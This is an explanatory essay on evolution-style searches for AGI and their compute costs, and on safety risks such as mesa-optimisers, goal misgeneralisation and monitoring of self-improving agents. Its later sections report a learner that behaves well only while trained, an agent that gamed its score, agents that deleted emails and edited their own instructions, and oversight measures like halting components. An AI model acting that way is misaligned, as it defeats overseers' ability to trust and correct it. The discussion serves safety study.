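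One kind of evidence is convergent evolution, in which the same ability evolves separately in different lineages. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses later evolved memory and tool use, and crows and elephants also became clever separately from us. The selection effect guarantees only that our own ancestors became intelligent, not that these other lineages did, so the evolution of fairly clever animals from ones with simple nervous systems can't have been very unlikely, at least on Earth. This evidence can't show that neurons were easy to evolve, because they may have evolved only once.

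The timing of evolution provides another clue. Suppose intelligence required n steps in a fixed order, each so unlikely that it would usually take longer than the Earth stays habitable. The chance of completing all of them within a time t is then proportional to tⁿ. People appeared after about 4.5 billion years, and the planet may stay habitable for another 1.1 billion. Among planets where intelligence evolves in time, the share where it does so as early as it did here is

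(4.5/5.6)ⁿ

This gives 52% for three steps, 22% for seven, and about three in ten billion for a hundred. There were probably only a few such steps, so luck can't have sped up evolution throughout.

This argument limits the number of hard steps but not how hard each one was. A single step with odds of one in a trillion would leave the same record as one with odds of one in ten. If the unlikely steps were the origin of life or of complex cells, they don't matter to engineers, who start with working computers and artificial neurons. The evolution of clever animals into people matters much more, and as far as we know it has happened only once. Shulman and Bostrom point out that this could be because the first species to get there takes over the planet. That seems plausible, but it means we have the least evidence about the part of the process that matters most for AGI.

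The table shows how long it would take for each estimated amount of compute to become affordable, starting from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The middle column assumes that spending grows until a single run costs 1% of world output and then stays there.

| Estimate | FLOP | Years if compute grows fivefold a year | Years if spending stops at 1% of world output | Years with a fixed budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
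| 10,000 short tests on a foundation model | 5 × 10²⁸ | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| Evolution, after the savings Cotra expected by 2100 | 10³⁶ | 13 | 35 | 54 |
| Evolution, Cotra's 2020 figure | 10⁴¹ | 20 | 64 | 83 |
| The same, with one-in-a-million luck | 10⁴⁷ | 29 | 98 | 117 |
| Shulman and Bostrom's highest figure | 3 × 10⁵¹ | 35 | 124 | 143 |

### Yudkowsky's objection to biological estimates

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI safety research, argued in 2021 that estimates like these should be thrown out. He thought brains, evolution and computers use computation so differently that a figure for one is almost useless for estimating another. Scott Alexander's review *Bio Anchors* (2022) reports that when Yudkowsky did engage with the method, he placed the right comparison somewhere between evolution and a human childhood. Evolution finds things by blind chance, while a child's mind learns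 as much as it can from each experience. New ideas in AI move the field away from evolution's way of searching and towards the child's way of learning, so he expected Cotra's approach to predict AGI too late.

Defenders of the evolution anchor mostly reply that it was only ever a soft upper limit. According to a comment on Sempere's post, Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, emphasised its use as an upper limit. The anchor is much easier to defend this way, because engineers only have to do no worse than natural selection. But an upper limit still has to include everything evolution used, so the environment and hidden luck matter.

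Yudkowsky seems right that the figure shouldn't serve as a best guess, because there is no reason to expect a search designed by people to be exactly as wasteful as evolution. Later events have also supported his view of the dates. Astral Codex Ten's retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, credits Cotra's report with anticipating the importance of scale and finds that most of the assumptions its critics attacked have held up, but says that the report's forecast, centred on the 2050s, "no longer seems plausible". The faster-than-forecast progress came mainly from scaling up models trained on human data, so it isn't evidence that rerunning evolution has become more practical.

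### A trillion times more compute

In 2021, Kokotajlo asked instead what researchers could have built by the end of 2020 if computers had suddenly become a trillion times faster in 2016, with memory to match. The largest projects of that time, such as GPT-3 and AlphaStar, used about 10²³ FLOP, so their equivalents would have had about 10³⁵ FLOP.

Of the five projects Kokotajlo described, the closest to Clune's idea is a planet-sized virtual world in which simple creatures evolve for up to a billion simulated years. By Cotra's figure, it would need a million times more compute than the 10³⁵ available. Kokotajlo suggested that researchers could make up the difference because evolution is so inefficient. The savings might well be that large, but Shulman and Bostrom found no way to check that guess.

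Another project evolves organisations instead of animals. It starts with a language model of 10¹⁷ parameters, many copies of which divide up tasks and check each other's work. Kokotajlo allowed each organisation 100 million calls to the model at 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per call, or 6 × 10²⁵ in total. With 50,000 organisations in each of 50,000 generations, the cost formula gives

2.5 × 10⁹ candidates × 1 run × 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP = 1.5 × 10³⁵ FLOP

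A commenter noted that running a model takes only about a third as much computation per word as training it, which lowers the total. The commenter also objected that the calculation unrealistically assumes each call produces only one word. Longer calls would raise the total.

Kokotajlo put the chance of transformative AI in this scenario at 90%, while Cotra's distribution implied about 50%. He thought disagreement over this number was the main reason people's timelines differed. After talking to sceptics, he acknowledged that even a trillion times more compute might not be enough, for example if larger models stopped improving at the expected rate.

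The most telling objection concerned a project to simulate human brains from imperfect scans and let selection fix the mistakes. A critic calculated that simulating a nematode this way would take 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or about $3 of computing. As far as the critic knew, nobody had convincingly simulated a worm, so a lack of compute could hardly be the obstacle. Kokotajlo answered that worms are harder to simulate per neuron than people, and that it was unclear whether anyone had tried his method. Neither of them had looked closely at the research on worms. Still, the example shows how a project can have an affordable compute estimate and fail because nobody knows how to specify it.

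Another critic objected that nothing in the scenario connects its 50,000 generations to what would evolve. This applies to every estimate in the table, because a FLOP count can show that a search is affordable but not that it would find anything. Researchers have measured how language models improve with compute over many orders of magnitude. There is no comparable curve for open-ended evolution, and the original POET eventually stopped producing new courses.

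Another objection, in an exchange about *Review of Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, was that the argument matters only if that much compute will be available soon. Kokotajlo replied that he had not assumed this. His method first estimates the compute required with 2020's knowledge, then separately forecasts when people could afford it. Starting from Grok 4's level, reaching 10³⁵ FLOP would take about 12 years if compute grows fivefold a year and 48 years with a fixed budget.

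One commenter, who had read only the question and not Kokotajlo's answers, thought it would probably be more productive to use the extra compute for meta-learning, architecture search and AI-generating algorithms than just for bigger networks, since those methods could lead to fundamentally better learning algorithms. This is Clune's bet, and if it worked, the 10³⁵ FLOP would achieve more.

### Easy paths and hard paths

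Richard Ngo's *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development* (2020) contrasts two hypotheses about the environments in which this compute would be used to train learners. On the "easy paths" hypothesis, many environments would lead an ordinary training process to general intelligence. On the "hard paths" hypothesis, such environments are rare, and learners in most environments get stuck with narrow skills. This could happen even in an environment where a generally intelligent agent would score best, because training improves a learner step by step and the early steps may not lead toward general intelligence.

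His main evidence is the history of AI. Researchers once expected chess to require general intelligence, and later had similar hopes for other games. In each case, training produced a system that was excellent at the game and useless at everything else.

Ngo also imagines giving another species as many neurons as people have, without the extra weight or energy use, and letting its brain evolve for a hundred million years while its body stays the same. He expects most species to become better at what they already do, and few to discover scientific laws. Most animals are too solitary to need language, or lack the hands that would make complicated tools worthwhile. If our own intelligence depended on a lucky combination of group living, cooking, long childhoods, nimble fingers and much else, an environment generator would have to reproduce the important parts, and we don't know which those are.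 As with Shulman and Bostrom's planets, we can't conclude that such environments are common just because ours produced intelligence.

Under the hard paths hypothesis, cheap compute does little to make up for a lack of understanding, because an environment that rewards narrow skill will keep rewarding it however long the run lasts. The formula for total compute must then also include the number of environments a search has to try before it finds a good one, and nobody has a way to estimate that number.

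Several readers disagreed. One argued that researchers had plenty of unsolved tasks and too little compute. The lack of a simulator had never been what kept anyone from mastering Go, and GPT-3 hadn't gone through all its training text even once. Ngo replied that this described the present, while he was concerned with the coming decades. He asked whether researchers would know what to train on if they had 10,000 times more compute and the algorithms of ten years later. More recent experience gives his critics some support. Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale* mostly dismisses the idea that better reinforcement learning environments will push AI progress above its already fast trend.

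Another reader argued that language was hard for evolution to get started, because it is useful only if others already speak it. A model trained on text doesn't have this problem, since it begins with a complete language and the concepts it expresses. Ngo accepted the point and agreed that GPT-3's range of abilities had made him think the environment mattered less than he had supposed.

That concession barely helps the case for an AI-generating algorithm that starts from scratch. GPT-3 shows that human writing is an unusually good environment, and people spent thousands of years producing it. A search that didn't use human writing would have to create something equally rich, and an estimate of the compute it needs should include that work.

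## What risks come from a process whose product nobody designed?

If a search like this produced AGI, its builders would know how they had scored the candidates but might not know how the winner worked or what it would try to do. In the 2019 essay recommending his approach, Clune wrote that he thought it was more dangerous than design by hand, partly because of this uncertainty.

### Clune's own warnings

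Clune considered a sudden jump the largest risk specific to his approach. A project might achieve little of interest for years, then advance rapidly when someone combines the right parts with enough compute, even if the same amount of compute had achieved little before. The first scientist to succeed might realise it only afterwards. Clune thought this unlikely to happen soon and expected signs of progress first. He saw no such danger in training a computer to play Go or generate text, which he thought would never suddenly make it sentient. Text generation now looks like a poor example, at least for abilities, because language models learned to pick up new tasks from a prompt without anyone designing them to.

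A sudden jump in capability is more likely if the search lacks a key ingredient than if it only lacks compute. Compute gets cheaper gradually, so researchers should see partial successes along the way. But compute can become abundant long before anyone finds a missing ingredient, such as the rare environments in Ngo's "hard paths" hypothesis, and the discovery could then have a large effect at once. The hypothesis therefore makes this route to AGI less likely to work soon, but makes a sudden arrival more likely if it does work.

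Clune's second worry was that making agents compete to survive, as in natural evolution, could favour violence, jealousy and deception. A researcher might not intend this, or even notice that the rewards encourage it. If such a brutal world seemed the fastest way to AGI, some organisations would have a reason to build one despite the danger.

Any race to build powerful AI creates pressure to cut corners. The risk specific to this approach is that cutting corners could shape the resulting AI's character. Clune thought that training tasks built from human material might make the AI better at understanding people. That would probably help it communicate, but an agent can understand people well without caring about them.

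Clune's other concerns are less specific to this approach. He expected an AI-generating algorithm to produce a larger black box than manual design would, but he conceded that ordinary neural networks may become so hard to understand that the difference won't matter. Every kind of AI also raises the question of whether artificial agents can suffer, but a search modelled on evolution could create a vast number of agents that live and die on the way to the final product. Nobody knows whether they would feel anything. Clune asked whether society should ban algorithms that cause such suffering, and left the question open.

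He gave three reasons for publishing anyway. He believed technology does more good than harm, though he acknowledged this one could be an exception. He thought people could prepare better for a danger they knew about. He also found it hard to imagine that society would leave the fastest path to AGI unexplored. Some of the people he consulted disagreed.

### How a learner can acquire the wrong goal

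*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) explains how a learner could end up with a goal that nobody chose, even without brutal competition. The paper defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possibilities, such as plans, for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. By this definition, the person who designed a bottle cap was an optimiser, but the cap isn't, because it keeps water in the bottle without searching for ways to do so.

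Training is also a search, and it may produce a network that carries out a search of its own, which Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimiser. Training keeps whatever performs well, so the network's internal objective only has to lead to good scores during training. Mesa-optimisers can arise in ordinary training as well as in meta-learning, so the problem isn't unique to Clune's approach. But Hubinger and colleagues thought the closest thing to mesa-optimisers in existing research was the bandit-playing networks of Wang and Duan, which learn while their weights stay fixed.

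In the simplest example, an agent earns a reward for reaching a door in a maze, and all the doors in training are red. An agent that heads for doors and an agent that heads for anything red earn the same reward, so training does not favour the first. In a maze with a blue door and a separate red object, the second agent will navigate skilfully to the red object instead of the door.

Adding a few blue doors might not be enough. Suppose both agents reach their targets 90% of the time, and one training maze in 100 has a blue door and a red object. The agent that seeks doors then scores 90%, and the agent that seeks red things scores 89.1%. If the outer loop tests each agent on 100 mazes, luck typically moves a score by about three percentage points. That is more than the 0.9-point gap between the agents, so the loop will often keep the wrong one.

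Trained agents have made this kind of mistake. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents that learned to reach a coin in a fixed position. When the coin was moved, an agent could still avoid obstacles competently but go to the wrong place. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes a related experiment in which agents earned rewards for opening boxes and needed one key for each. In the test, they kept collecting keys long after they had more than they could use.

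Better predictions will help an agent that fails because it predicts the results of its actions badly, but they can make these failures worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* points out that an agent pursuing the wrong goal plans more competently towards it when its predictions improve. Using cheap compute to produce more capable learners therefore won't necessarily correct their goals.

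There are good reasons to doubt the stronger claim about learners that search for plans internally. The coin and key experiments don't show that the agents did this, since simple habits could produce the same behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that internal search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for an agent to have a coherent goal, and that the conditions that produce mesa-optimisers are very poorly understood. They also discuss a learner that understands its training and behaves well only while training lasts. The pretence would take some computation, which might put such a learner at a disadvantage, but they can't say how large. They call this part of their analysis speculative. The risk of a wrong goal doesn't depend on that speculation, because the simpler failures have already happened.

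An environment generator could be part of the remedy. Hubinger and colleagues point to research on inferring an agent's goals by choosing environments in which different goals lead to different behaviour. A generator could use the same principle to make mazes with blue doors. But a generator that selects tasks for learning progress won't necessarily make such mazes, and no generator can separate two things that occur together in every world it can build.

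### The tension between novelty and control

Open-ended search makes the designer's influence even less direct. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, distinguish what the experimenter wants, what the program rewards, and what the resulting agents pursue. In ordinary machine learning, the reward is usually a direct translation of the experimenter's aim, but in open-ended search it is more of a guess about what might eventually achieve that aim. For example, if someone used natural evolution to produce intelligence, the program would reward survival and reproduction. The reward could miss the experimenter's aim, and the agents' goals could also differ from the reward.

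Ecoffet and colleagues suggest that the second of these gaps may sometimes be desirable. People have used reason to question their inherited drives and pursue justice, love and creativity instead of as many descendants as possible. Ecoffet and colleagues think nearly everything of moral worth came from this. But people judge that outcome by human values, and an AI's designers would be in the position of evolution, not of people. An AI that outgrew its designers' incentives might be just as satisfied with the result, however it affected the designers. Ecoffet and colleagues recognise that safety may depend on whether such agents would respect people's moral worth, and think agents would be more likely to reach human moral conclusions if ethical truths are objective. Philosophers disagree about whether they are.

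Biology offers mixed evidence on how well people can control such processes. Breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations. But cane toads released in Australia caused great ecological damage without solving the problem they were brought in for, and an attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees". The breeders selected directly for the trait they wanted, while the other interventions set off long chains of effects in the wild. This suggests that shaping a finished agent may be easier than steering the search that produces it.

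Ecoffet and colleagues make few confident recommendations, but they propose experiments to run while little is at stake. One would copy an open-ended search partway through and continue the copies with different random numbers to see how far the results diverge. Another would have novelty search find as many behaviours as possible without ever trying one that drives a robot into a wall. This is difficult because the search must predict which untried behaviours are dangerous.

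### Safeguards for a system that keeps changing

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, argue that speed, novelty and safety form an "impossible triangle", in which improving two always worsens the third. They don't prove this, and it seems too strong, since a quick, exact check that rejects faulty programs can make a search safer with little loss of speed or useful novelty. They argue more convincingly that a safety test covers the system as it was when tested, while an open-ended system goes on to produce things unlike those it had produced by then.

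Existing agents have reportedly shown milder versions of this problem. When one agent's software compressed its memory, the agent lost an instruction to ask before acting and began deleting its user's emails. Another added to its own standing instructions, and people noticed the change in its behaviour only two weeks later.

One proposal is to limit the search, either by keeping it close to behaviour known to be safe or by capping how much each new product may differ from the last. A cap of 1% per version still allows a change of about 170% after a hundred steps in the same direction, because the changes compound. A limit measured from a fixed, tested version prevents this drift, but it also rules out most of the novelty that makes open-ended search attractive.

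Human review works well at a small scale. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrites its own software, produced 80 agents in two weeks, about six a day. At half an hour per agent, one person could review them all in about three hours a day. If the system ran a hundred times faster, the same reviews would take 36 people working full-time. Sheth and colleagues therefore suggest that simple automatic monitors screen everything and pass doubtful cases to more capable models or to people.

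They also want the system to be tested continuously by separate evaluators that improve alongside it. A side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine illustrates the need for this. Zhang and colleagues found that one version had achieved a perfect score without solving the problem the score was supposed to measure. They were monitoring the agents' code changes as well as their scores, and the archive's record of each change showed how the version had earned its result.

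Zhang and colleagues ran the agents in isolated environments with strict time limits, and found no evidence of malicious behaviour. They are confident that their experiments were safe, but say that larger versions might not be. One option they suggest is a part of the system that the agent can't modify and that can evaluate and halt the rest.

Sheth and colleagues would limit the release of these systems by keeping them in isolated test environments or restricting their real-world actions while oversight methods mature. They would allow freer exploration in art and games than in medicine or robotics, and would require audits of sufficiently capable systems. They note the objection that excessive caution could delay valuable applications, and reply that they want early safety analysis, not broad limits on development.

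Some evidence suggests that systems can become less safe as they improve themselves. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) found that every model tested became less safe after training on data it had generated, and that the decline grew as training continued. However, *SEABench* (2026) criticises earlier work on self-improving agents for comparing average safety before and after self-improvement without showing that self-improvement caused particular failures. Some of those failures could have been due to chance.

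Testing only the final version isn't enough because, as *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes, a correct final program doesn't show that the versions before it ran safely. The paper also found that systems recovered better from failures shared across versions when they edited the original program instead of the failed one, although the benefit depended on which editor made the changes. This gives developers a reason to keep old versions. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) recommends tracing safety-relevant changes through all the later systems that inherit them.

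### The 2026 dispute over self-improving AI

Recursive, the company Clune co-founded, is one of several developers trying to automate AI research. The Star's *Notable researchers join US$4bil effort to build self-improving AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are also pursuing recursive self-improvement. Recursive's chief executive, Richard Socher, said in Amazon's July announcement of its contract with the company that Recursive's system could already outperform years of human optimisation, and that its advantage would compound as its research ran autonomously. Socher was describing his own company's product, and his claim doesn't establish that each improvement will help produce the next.

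Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) explains that some companies use the term whenever AI contributes to improving a model, while others reserve it for AI that does so without people. Anthropic says that Claude now leads 26% of the company's model research and development, where "leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision. OpenAI says it has built an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks.

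Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the non-profit Future of Life Institute, sees such figures as steps towards full autonomy, which he calls "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity". He worries mainly about speed, because AI works much faster than people and each step could leave them less time to react. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, is less alarmed. He told the Associated Press that researchers have used older models to help write the code for newer ones for years, and that attempts to have models improve AI systems have brought minor gains but no big creative leaps. Aguirre thinks companies are now much closer to such leaps.

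Thickstun's history usefully corrects the idea that self-improvement begins on a particular day. But in that history people chose what to build and when to use it, so it offers limited reassurance about a process that runs without those choices. Aguirre's concern about speed applies even without a sudden creative leap, because many small changes can also come faster than people can review them.

Clune still defends working on the technology. He expects someone to invent it whatever he does, thinks the benefits are more likely than not to outweigh the risks, and says that Recursive will prioritise safety. He has a financial interest in Recursive, but he made much the same argument in 2019, long before the company existed. Even if the invention is inevitable, developers may still have some control over how soon it happens. Several leaders of AI companies seem to think so, since they joined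 a call in September 2026 to slow the technology's development.
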